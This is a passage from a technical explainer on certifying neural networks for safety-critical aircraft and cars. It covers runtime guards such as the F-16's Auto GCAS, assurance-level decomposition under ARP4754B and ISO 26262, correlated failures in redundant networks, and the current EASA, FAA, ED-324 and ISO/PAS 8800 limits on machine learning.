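The F-16 fighter has carried a guard of this second type since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and compares this path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has not acted when there is almost no time left to avoid the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre itself.

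Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

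This is good evidence that a guard can save lives, but weaker evidence for a Level A claim. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate of no more than about one in 560 recoveries. The primary controller is also a person, and a neural network may make different mistakes. In addition, the F-16 does not need a civil certificate.

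### Which parts still need Level A

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft first issued in 2017, applies the same idea to any "complex function". Cima and colleagues explain that the complex function can go without the usual evidence if the safety monitor, the switch and the recovery function all have it. They add that EASA does not recognise the 2017 edition as an acceptable means of compliance.

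For large aircraft, the levels come from ARP4754B. It gives designers two options when a catastrophe would require errors in at least two independent parts. Beland (2008), in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, a Boeing presentation, explained them while the committee was drafting the previous edition:

- One part is at Level A, and the others are no lower than Level C.
- Two parts are at Level B, and any others are no lower than Level C.

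In both cases, integrating the parts stays at Level A. No part may be assigned a level lower than its own errors would require. If an error in the network could by itself cause a hazardous failure, the network must be at least Level B.

The first option suits a guarded network, because it puts the heaviest burden on the part that engineers can verify. The levels might then be:

| Part | Function at Level A | Function at ASIL D |
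|---|---|---|
| Learned component | C, if its own errors require no more | QM(D) |
| Monitor and switch | A | D(D) |
| Fallback controller | A | D(D) |
| Sensor data that the guard relies on | A | D(D) |
| Integration of the whole | A | D |

The next part of this section explains the notation in the automotive column. EASA does not allow assurance levels to be lowered among the items inside a learned component, so the split in levels has to be between the component and its guard.

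Beland distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functionally independent parts have different functions and requirements, so one wrong requirement cannot affect both. Design-independent parts have different designs, which protects against a shared programming error or a faulty tool. Two teams that write separate programs from the same requirement achieve only design independence. On Qantas Flight 72, a second program written to the same flawed procedure could have accepted the same false reading. With only design independence, the function stays at Level A, although designers may still lower the levels of the individual programs.

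Designers may not apply the rule repeatedly, because the text requires every later split to obey the limits for the original failure condition. Beland jokingly uses the name "DALgebra" for the forbidden reasoning, in which A becomes two Bs, each B becomes two Cs, and four Level C items add up to Level A. Certification authorities had raised this problem in comments on the draft. Responding to a related concern, Beland said that two Level B parts "don't easily make a Level A function".

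### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Decomposition, the equivalent rule in ISO 26262, lets designers replace one ASIL D requirement with two redundant ones, each of which would satisfy the original by itself. Three splits are possible:

| Split | Typical use |
|---|---|
| C(D) and A(D) | A main channel with a modest independent check |
| B(D) and B(D) | Two channels of equal weight |
| D(D) and QM(D) | A complex function with a fully developed safety mechanism |

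The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the original safety goal. "B(D)" means that the team develops the element to ASIL B as one half of an ASIL D argument. An off-the-shelf ASIL B part does not qualify until someone has shown that it is independent of its partner. The pairs are easy to remember because each adds up to 4 if QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. Unlike ARP4754B, the automotive rules allow repeated splitting, so a B(D) element can become two A(D) elements.

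The two elements must be independent in the strict sense described earlier, with no common cause or cascading failures, so two copies of one design do not qualify. When one element performs the function and the other guards it, the guard should get the higher level.

Suppose that a car's network finds obstacles and commands the brakes, and that sudden hard braking on an empty motorway is an ASIL D hazard. A conventional limiter at D(D) could refuse hard braking unless a radar also reports an obstacle, which would leave the network at QM(D). The limiter does nothing for a pedestrian whom the network misses, because the network then issues no command to check. To cover that hazard, the guard would have to find the pedestrian itself. (Carmakers use several arrangements of this kind in their products.)

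### One in a billion or one in a million

Suppose that a learned channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and that its monitor misses one such failure in 100,000. If the misses are independent of whatever made the channel fail, the combined rate is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

This meets the target for a catastrophic failure condition, although a channel that fails once in 10,000 hours would be hopeless by itself. Now suppose that 1% of the channel's failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as a dirty lens on a camera they share:

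10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour

The result is a thousand times worse. Improving the monitor on the other 99% of failures would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. To stay near 10⁻⁹, designers would have to keep the share of failures that defeat both the learned component and the monitor to about one in 100,000.

Testing cannot easily establish a share that small. By the rule of three, testers would have to see the monitor catch 300,000 channel failures in a row. At one failure every 10,000 hours, that takes 3 billion hours, the same as for a single unguarded component. Testers could speed this up by creating failures deliberately, but only if the artificial failures resembled the real ones, including those nobody had thought of.

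Engineers therefore have to use the design to argue that the monitor and the component it guards will fail independently. For Auto GCAS the argument is fairly good. The monitor uses position, speed and a map rather than judging the pilot's flying, and this data stays accurate if the pilot loses consciousness. Engineers could not make a comparable argument for a second camera network that checks the first.

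### Why separate designs fail together

The classic evidence comes from an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986). *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program from one specification without communicating. If their mistakes had been independent, two versions would rarely have failed on the same input, but they did so significantly more often than independence would predict.

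Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 how this can happen. According to *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), the cause lies in the inputs, some of which are hard for everybody. Suppose that one picture in a thousand is hard, that each of two networks gets 10% of the hard pictures wrong, and that neither ever fails on an easy one. Each network then fails on one picture in 10,000. Even if their errors on the hard pictures are unrelated, the chance that both fail on a given picture is:

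10⁻³ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵

Multiplying the two average failure rates would have given 10⁻⁸, which is a thousand times too low.

Measurements on neural networks fit this explanation. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) describes a search for pairs of networks that fail independently. Failures were still not independent when the researchers compared only pictures about which the networks were similarly unsure, so they trained networks specifically to make different mistakes. This brought the correlation between failures below 0.3, and in one case to 0.07, but statistical tests still rejected independence. For two networks with the same low failure rate, a correlation of 0.07 means that about 7% of one network's failures are shared by the other, which is worse than the 1% in the earlier example. The networks tested had ordinary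 error rates, and nobody knows whether the correlation would be higher or lower for very rare failures.

Buying the second network from a different company may not help much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write and check software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence because vendors train on overlapping public data. It also cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If that also holds for camera networks, two excellent networks could be less likely to catch each other's errors than two mediocre ones.

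Redundancy still helps when failures are correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which majority voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. That threefold reduction is useful for most software, but the monitor has to supply a factor of 100,000.

Two channels can also share data. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes two checks on a satellite catalogue. Both checks imported the same constants, so an error in a constant could never make them disagree. A landing network and its monitor would have the same weakness if developers labelled the training pictures with data from a faulty survey and the monitor used that survey too.

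### Guarding an envelope and guarding a camera

Guards work best when engineers can define danger in quantities that conventional sensors measure, such as height, speed and separation from another aircraft. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations in which neural networks flew groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, yet a guard provably prevented every collision. The fallback did not need advance verification either, because a checker confirmed that its plan was safe before letting the main controller act. A network could therefore serve as the fallback too, leaving the checker as the part that engineers have to trust. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move and on knowing where the other aircraft are.

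Cima and colleagues describe a system closer to the runway network. A neural network finds the centreline while an aircraft taxis, and a monitor stops the aircraft in any of three situations:

- Satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far.
- A conventional vision program disagrees strongly with the network about the centreline.
- A second network judges that the camera picture is unlike the training pictures.

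The navigation check is the strongest because it does not use the camera. The conventional vision program has a different design but may perform poorly in the same glare.

During a landing, a monitor could likewise use satellite navigation and a runway survey to calculate roughly where the runway's corners should appear. With a position accurate to ten metres, it could detect that the network had identified a motorway, or a taxiway 150 metres to the side, as the runway, but it could not detect an error of five metres. The designers would then have to show that errors too small for the monitor to detect are never catastrophic, or find a more accurate position source. If that source were accurate enough to catch every dangerous error, the aircraft could use it to land without the network.

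Often no such source exists. For example, a network may look for birds, people or vehicles on the runway, which are in no survey and may carry no transmitter. Cima and colleagues observe that recognising runway incursions is part of situational awareness, not control, and that a monitor for it may need to be as complex as the component it checks.

### Recognising an unfamiliar picture

A monitor without an independent source can still check whether the network is operating in familiar conditions. An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input could have come from the same range of conditions as the training data. EASA expects applicants to detect inputs outside the operational design domain and to have a safe response ready. It considers detection relatively simple for a few sensor readings but much harder for images.

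A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and the pictures a camera could take are a tiny, irregular part of the possible combinations. Detectors therefore reduce each picture to a few features. Cima and colleagues point out that a picture with abnormal features is itself abnormal, but one with normal features may still be abnormal in some way that the features leave out.

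Conventional code can calculate simple image features, such as average brightness or contrast, and developers could verify that code to Level A. Checks on these features would catch a blocked lens or a night-time picture sent to a network meant for daytime use, and would accept a picture of a motorway in good daylight.

More powerful detectors are themselves learned. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar pictures badly, so a large error is a warning. But developers train the detector on data with the same gaps as the data for the network it monitors, and they cannot trace the detector's weights or specify its behaviour any better than the network's. The developers of the taxiing system did not trust their autoencoder to enforce safety and used it only alongside the other two checks.

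False alarms are another limitation. At ten pictures a second, a detector that wrongly rejects one picture in 10,000 raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. Requiring several rejections in a row before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but delay genuine warnings. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would not catch the mistakes a network makes on familiar ones, such as those counted in the 1% error rate used earlier for the runway network.

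### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

A taxiing aircraft can brake, and most aircraft on approach can climb away and try again, but neither response is always safe. Cima and colleagues note that standing still may be dangerous on a runway or a motorway, and they think defining the recovery may be the hardest part of the design. An aircraft with no engine power or almost no fuel cannot climb away, so the simpler system guarding it would also have to locate the runway.

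Other functions have to continue whatever happens. If losing pitch control is catastrophic, the fallback must control pitch until the aircraft has landed, and it needs Level A evidence for that entire task. The network can make the flight smoother or save fuel, but it does not reduce the amount of Level A software needed.

The handover can also cause problems. A fallback that takes over during a steep turn has to start from the state in which the learned component left the aircraft. Rapid switching between the two controllers may also make the aircraft behave in ways that neither would produce alone.

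### Is the guard really simpler?

Hobbs and colleagues make a strong argument for guarding. Keeping a vehicle safe is often a much smaller problem than operating it well, and it does not grow as the primary controller becomes more complex. Engineers can apply conventional methods, including mathematical proof, to the small problem and leave the large one to a network that nobody fully understands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly treats verified envelopes as a practical complement where the learned parts cannot be completely verified. Auto GCAS shows that such a system can work outside the laboratory.

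Cima and colleagues argue that a monitor able to recognise every fault in a complex task must itself be complex, so engineers could probably build a more reliable system by improving the main component instead. Even if a monitor detected every failure, the function could still fail constantly. They conclude that the network, the software that tracks its results over time and the out-of-distribution detector should together keep a high assurance level, and that adding a guard cannot lower it. Daedalean, which helped write the report, was developing avionics based on neural networks, so it had a commercial interest in regulators accepting evidence about the network itself.

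Each argument is sound for different tasks. A system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground needs no information about the pilot's mission, so the guard is simpler. The objection is hard to answer for a network that reports whether the runway is clear, because checking the report means looking at the runway again. The safety nets for collision avoidance are an unusual third case, because engineers already have the correct answer for every grid point and can store the exceptions.

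Before adding a guard, Hobbs and colleagues would ask whether a simple controller could do the whole job. If it could, they would use that controller without a network or a guard. A guard adds cost, parts that can fail and more evidence to collect, and they do not regard it as a substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller.

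## How far do aviation authorities let machine learning go today?

European guidance currently rules out learned components at Level A and Level B. A joint committee of industry and regulators is drafting a standard that goes no higher than Level C. A well-documented American project is at Level D. Putting a guard around a network does not raise these limits, though it may let a Level C network contribute to a more critical function.

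### The European limit

The limit comes from a short passage in Concept Paper Issue 2, which EASA published in March 2024. It depends on how developers train the component. In supervised learning they use labelled examples, such as pictures with the runway's corners marked. In unsupervised learning the data has no labels and the training program looks for patterns, for instance by sorting engine vibrations into groups. EASA sets three restrictions:

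- A component trained by supervised learning may not contain any item at Level A or B, which leaves Level C as the highest.
- A component trained by unsupervised learning may contain only Level D items.
- Developers may not lower the assurance level of any item inside the component.

EASA's two reasons are that it has little experience of how the guidance works in operation and that it cannot yet offer a means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. Methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature, and EASA cites the generalisation bound as an example.

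Neither reason implies that a neural network can never be safe enough for Level A, but the first will take a long time to overcome. A few years of service at Level C would show whether applicants and inspectors can make the guidance work. It would provide very little evidence about whether a network could meet the target failure rate for catastrophic failures, which is 10,000 times lower than the target for major failures.

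The restriction covers the whole component, including the conventional processing before and after the network. If a developer combined the runway network and the ordinary code that calculates the aircraft's height into one component, developing that code to Level A would take the component over the limit.

EASA also classifies applications by how much authority they have, using numbered levels that are separate from the lettered ones. At AI Level 1, the system advises, and a person decides and acts. At AI Level 2, it can act by itself while a person supervises and can override it. At AI Level 3, it has full authority, with a person monitoring it remotely or not at all. Issue 2 covers only AI Levels 1 and 2. If the runway network steered the autopilot under the pilots' supervision, it would be at AI Level 2 because of its authority and at Level A because of the harm its errors could cause.

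The concept paper is not law, and EASA does not consider it definitive guidance. It can still bind an applicant through a special condition, a requirement that EASA adds when its normal rules do not cover a new feature. EASA wrote one such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after receiving a proposal to build a deep neural network into a system awaiting certification. The condition supplements the rules for small aeroplanes and requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the concept paper's first issue. EASA justified it by saying that the existing rules did not adequately address explainability or ethics.

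### Have the newer proposals moved the limit?

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, as the first formal step towards turning its guidance into rules. EASA describes it as a response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and has an article on how they apply to aviation. The notice contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. A second notice, due in 2026 according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), is supposed to connect these specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic.

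The first consultation closed in February 2026. In its paper for the September conference of aviation authorities, EASA still called the specifications a proposal and did not list the second notice among its recent work. According to Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the current phase of EASA's AI programme runs until 2027.

The proposal keeps a limit on criticality. EASA confirmed this in comments published in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, along with a ban on safety-related systems that go on learning in service. It did not name a level there. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary by a website about drone rules, is more specific. It lists these exclusions:

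- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that learn during operation
- hybrid AI, which combines several techniques, where the effect on safety is high
- AI tools that verify other systems without an independent human check

If 120magl's wording is accurate, the proposal differs from Issue 2 in two ways. First, its exclusion applies to systems, whereas Issue 2 restricts the items inside a component. Read strictly, it could keep a Level C network out of a landing system that might cause a catastrophe, even with a Level A guard outside the component. Second, the proposal may allow machine learning at roughly Level B, which Issue 2 does not. Its assurance levels run from AL2 to AL6, and the missing AL1 is presumably the one for catastrophic failures, so AL2 would correspond roughly to Level B. Level A remains excluded either way, but whether Level B is allowed will depend on the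 final text.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, took comments until 12 August, and still lists it as a proposal. The issue adds AI Level 3 and two techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules (EASA, 2026). Covering more techniques or more autonomy does not raise the permitted criticality, and EASA did not mention any change to that ceiling in its announcement.

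*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that EASA wants to give credit for a "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that a system makes flying safer overall, an EASA board could reduce the required assurance level by one. Under Issue 2's ceiling, a Level B function reduced to Level C could then use a learned component. The post adds that the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so a Level A function would not qualify.

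The same post describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to collect data. The runway network could accumulate operating hours this way without endangering anyone if the crew and the autopilot ignored its output, but far too slowly to support a Level A claim.

### The draft standard and its W

Authorities usually prefer to endorse an industry standard, as they did with DO-178C. The standard for machine learning is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It comes from the joint EUROCAE and SAE working group that earlier published the Statement of Concerns about existing standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that it keeps the existing standards for systems, software and electronics and adds a new layer between them.

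Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing coming up the right. The draft standard adds a second V for training, which makes a W. For a less critical version of the runway network, perhaps one that only helps pilots check their alignment, the work would run roughly as follows:

1. System engineers carry out the usual hazard assessment. If the result is higher than Level C, they cannot use the standard.
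2. They write requirements for the component, such as the five-pixel limit and the airports and weather in which it must work. Reviewers check that these are correct and complete.
3. The team collects and labels pictures, checks their quality, and divides them into sets for training, validation and testing.
4. Engineers design the network, train it and freeze it.
5. They verify the data and the trained network against the requirements. This completes the first V.
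6. Programmers and hardware engineers implement the network on the aircraft's computer under DO-178C and DO-254.
7. The team checks that the installed network still performs like the trained one, then integrates it into the system and tests the result. This completes the second V.

Step 7 must be done for the items together. If one processor prepares the image and another runs the network, each could meet its own requirements, yet the two together could still produce corners that differ from the trained version's.

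EASA's guidance follows the same W-shaped process and adds some detail. An applicant who relies on the training process as evidence needs to qualify the training tools. If the computer that runs the network changes, the applicant has to work out which objectives to meet again. EASA also wants explanations detailed enough for engineers and investigators to find the cause of an error, and explanations that tell pilots how far they can rely on an output at that moment. The system has to record data for monitoring and accident investigation. If an applicant cannot explain the network well enough, EASA expects other measures to reduce the remaining risk.

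SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue of ED-324 to supervised learning and to networks that stay fixed in service, and they leave out information security and human factors. They describe its Level C limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on initial guidance for Level A or B. An applicant at those levels would therefore have no industry standard to cite even if EASA lifted its own limit.

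For aircraft, the draft and EASA's concept paper agree. For the ground software used in air traffic management, they do not. That software has its own scales, called SWAL and AL, on which 1 is the most demanding level:

| Highest level allowed | Aircraft items | Air traffic software (SWAL) | Air traffic software (AL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 2, supervised learning | C | 3 | 4 |
| EASA Issue 2, unsupervised learning | D | 4 | 5 |
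| Draft ED-324, supervised learning only | C | 2 | 3 |

The draft would thus allow air traffic software one level above EASA's limit, so a developer could fully comply with the standard and still have a component that EASA would not accept.

Publication is late. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second for March 2026 and publication that June. EUROCAE's WG-114 working group page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Further documents planned for June 2027 will contain supporting information, examples and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require. The committee also plans a second issue covering more techniques, but its published plan for that issue mentions reinforcement learning but not Level A.

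Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that EASA was worried ED-324 would not be ready in time to support its rulemaking. The worry was reasonable, since the consultation on the first notice opened and closed while the standard was still a draft. EASA will recognise the standard only if it keeps covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, deals with the component from end to end, and reflects a wide range of industry practice.

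### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA started later, around 2021 or 2022, and chose to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, sets principles rather than detailed certification requirements. Applicants should use existing methods unless these are clearly inadequate, begin with less critical functions, and gain experience where the risks are lower, such as on experimental aircraft or drones. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before delivery, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. Initial approvals will be for learned AI. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design it.

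When a project raises a question that the rules do not cover, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, which records the problem and the agreed means of compliance. This allows work to start before a standard exists, but an agreement for one product may be of limited use to the next applicant.

The FAA is also uneasy about ED-324. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deliver. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to write requirements and provide evidence. The right-hand column applies them to the runway network:

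| Characteristic | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Distance between the reported and labelled corners |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the stated operating conditions | Response to a permitted runway, and to a motorway |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Average error on new approaches |
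| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How far the system can trust a set of corners |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output after a small change in the input | Movement of the corners when the picture gets slightly brighter |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Pictures from every permitted airport, angle and visibility |

The FAA uses "unintended behaviour" to mean outputs outside the design domain, a narrower meaning than is usual in software assurance. For example, a network that recognises a runway by the grass beside it may perform well on every approach within its domain. The FAA's definition would count the same faulty rule as intended behaviour at a grassy airport within the domain and unintended behaviour at a desert airport outside it. Evidence that the network works within its domain would not show why it works.

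The FAA is right to want measurements of the finished model, because even careful development can leave a neural network with known errors. At Levels C and D, these measurements can support a useful claim, especially if the system gives advice that a pilot can reject. At Level A, testing cannot provide strong enough evidence, so shifting the emphasis from the development process to the finished model would not by itself allow learned components at that level.

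### A cruise-level adviser and some road signs

The FAA's first detailed test case was a Recommended Cruise Level function, proposed by the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. The function is at Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a low-criticality function.

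Collins began with a white paper on the network's design and operating conditions, the data and training method, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the agreement. It applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, Collins received no reduction in the required assurance.

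Bezzecchi and two colleagues, including Darren Cofer of Collins, regard the project as proof that existing processes can certify new machine learning algorithms. That slightly overstates the result, because they report an agreed method of compliance, not an approved product in service. The task was also unusually suitable for certification, because engineers can check the network against the original algorithm, much as they could with the collision-avoidance tables.

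*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), by Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues, describes how to bring a system that detects and reads airport signs, which they had earlier designed for Level D, up to Level C. They used two neural networks with different designs, so that one could compensate for the other's errors, and managed the data more strictly. The paper is a case study of how an applicant might comply, not a certification. The method depends on how independently the two networks fail. Under EASA's Issue 2, an applicant could not put both networks in one component and use the redundancy to justify a lower level for either.

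EASA has worked through examples with manufacturers, including a visual landing system with Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system with Boeing. These examples show how parts of the guidance would apply to a camera-based system, and they helped EASA test its objectives, but they are not approvals.

In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of that year, but the September 2026 paper does not report one. EASA says industry is "already" exploring AI that assists aircrew, as well as uses in air traffic control and maintenance, and expects near-term applications to be "incremental rather than dramatic". Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve more independent systems, those at AI Level 2 or 3A, before 2035. He gave 2050 for AI Level 3B, where no person supervises the system.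 These dates are based on how much authority the AI has, and a Level A function that steers an aircraft would also have to meet the requirements for its criticality.

### Prudence or delay?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants authorities to be even stricter. It told Halldale that AI on board aircraft must meet the same standards as any other system, and that a "black box" nobody can understand or trace is unsuitable for safety-critical use. It also wants people to remain the only decision-makers. Pilots have an obvious interest in that last demand, but the first is reasonable. If a conventional flight-control program needs Level A evidence, a network doing the same job should need it too, even if it is difficult to produce.

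Manufacturers stress the benefits aviation loses by delaying machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for aerospace companies, expect it to help helicopter crews find casualties, notice unforeseen obstacles and cope with heavy workloads. They argue that if the FAA and EASA continue to ask for different evidence, companies will have to certify the same product twice, and some useful systems won't be worth the cost. They want the authorities to run joint pilot projects, accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement, and endorse ED-324 once it is available.

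Most of this complaint is about the lack of a common method rather than the limit on assurance levels. A system that points out a possible casualty or obstacle to an alert crew can often be assigned Level C or D, because its failure leaves the crew no worse off than having no system. The current limits already allow this. For such systems, a late standard and duplicated paperwork probably do more harm than the exclusion of Level A.

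The ceiling matters more when the network has to act and nobody can check it. EASA accepts that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods cannot achieve. Suppose that the only pilot of a small business jet becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and that without help the aircraft always crashes. A camera-based system that could land at almost any airfield, and failed in one emergency out of a hundred, would change the rate of such crashes to:

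10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

The figures are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. The system would prevent 99 of every 100 of these crashes and still miss the 10⁻⁹ target by a factor of ten. It would also need a safeguard, perhaps in conventional software, so that it doesn't take control from a healthy pilot. The proposed credit for a net safety benefit seems designed for this kind of argument, but according to the blog it would not cover catastrophic failures, where the argument is strongest.

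EASA has a reason to stop there, because the claimed benefit depends on the failure rate of one in a hundred holding in fog, at unfamiliar airfields and on damaged runways. An applicant could test a rate of that size far more easily than one in a billion, but only for the conditions included in the test landings. If EASA ever makes an exception to its Level A ceiling, an emergency function like this would be a better candidate than a network that flies every routine approach, because it would operate rarely and only when a crash was otherwise almost certain.

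## Why do cars drive with neural networks if ASIL D is so demanding?

ASIL D applies to malfunctions, and a neural network that overlooks a cyclist has usually not malfunctioned as ISO 26262 defines the term. The chip worked, the program ran as specified, and the network used the weights its programmers had installed. Such errors fall under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which has no integrity levels. Carmakers also design their systems so that the highest ASILs apply mainly to conventional parts, while an attentive driver or extra sensors compensate for many of the network's mistakes. US federal law does not require carmakers to follow either standard.

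### Errors without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise when everything works as built, and with foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting lane-keeping enough to fall asleep.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The paper reports that ISO 26262 could not handle perception. Under the standard, developers are expected to fix every error they find, but a perception system will always fail some test of a requirement such as locating every pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre. ISO 26262 also doesn't address whether the specified function is adequate, so a car that hits a pothole at full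 speed has not malfunctioned if its specification didn't say it should slow down for potholes.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. For a camera that detects pedestrians, they might contain:

| Area | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known and not hazardous | An adult crossing the road in daylight |
| 2 | Known and hazardous | Someone in dark clothes in front of a low sun |
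| 3 | Unknown and hazardous | Someone in an inflatable costume, which nobody tested and the network ignores |
| 4 | Unknown and not hazardous | An untested style of hat that makes no difference |

Developers try to shrink area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, and area 3, the unknown ones. They can deal with a known hazard by adding a sensor or switching the feature off in bad light. They look for unknown hazards through test drives, simulation and reports from cars in service, and each discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2. Nobody can prove that area 3 is empty, so developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

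Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list four principles for deciding what is acceptable:

- The new system is at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.
- It prevents more harm than it causes, which engineers call a positive risk balance.
- Its developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
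- It adds very little to the lowest natural death rate in the population. Werling and colleagues put the permitted addition at a twentieth of that rate, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour for someone who drives 400 hours a year.

BMW used a positive risk balance. In an example with invented figures, Werling and colleagues suppose that a billion hours of manual driving in traffic jams lead to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths:

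(140 + 10) ÷ 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The automated system has to stay below this rate by a safety factor, and must also do better than human drivers on deaths alone and on injuries of all kinds. This target is far easier to meet than aviation's because the baseline is human driving.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and its missing numbers

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full standard. This one extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to any element with an "AI model", which it defines as something that produces predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". In *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), Nolte, Salem and colleagues prefer this definition to the EU AI Act's, which could include any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules.

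Conventional code around the model stays under ISO 26262, as Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain.

The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers take safety requirements from the analysis of the whole vehicle, which they carry out under the other two standards.
2. They refine these into requirements for the AI system, such as a maximum error rate in rain.
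3. They specify, collect and check the datasets, looking for gaps that could affect safety. Every AI safety requirement must trace to requirements on the data, and back.
4. They choose the type of model and the architecture around it, then train the model.
5. They test the model alone, then within the AI system and the vehicle, and investigate the causes of its errors.
6. They monitor it in service, and must approve any modified version again before releasing it.

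Alongside this work, the developers build an assurance argument for the AI system, much like a safety case.

ISO/PAS 8800 has no counterpart to EASA's ceiling. It applies wherever an AI element has safety requirements, and Werling and colleagues note that it does not vary its methods by integrity level. It therefore gives no error rate that would make a network good enough for ASIL D. ISO explains that uses of AI differ too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argued for this approach on the grounds that fixed rules linking an integrity level to a set of measures hardly suit machine learning. But assessors then have to judge each argument without a common yardstick. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

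BMW's framework and Nolte and colleagues both point out that the document assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into a performance target for the network, but does not explain how to do so.

An example by Abbaspour and colleagues shows how hard that is. Their detector decides whether a car is on a road where its hands-off driving feature may operate. It must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it decides five times a second, it makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, so only the limit of one error in ten hours matters. At 100 km/h, that is one error per thousand kilometres. The illustrative target for the car is one undesired event per million kilometres, so something else must stop 999 out of every 1,000 errors from becoming an event. Abbaspour and colleagues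 call the example a proof of concept and propose tightening the limits until the measured risk meets the target.

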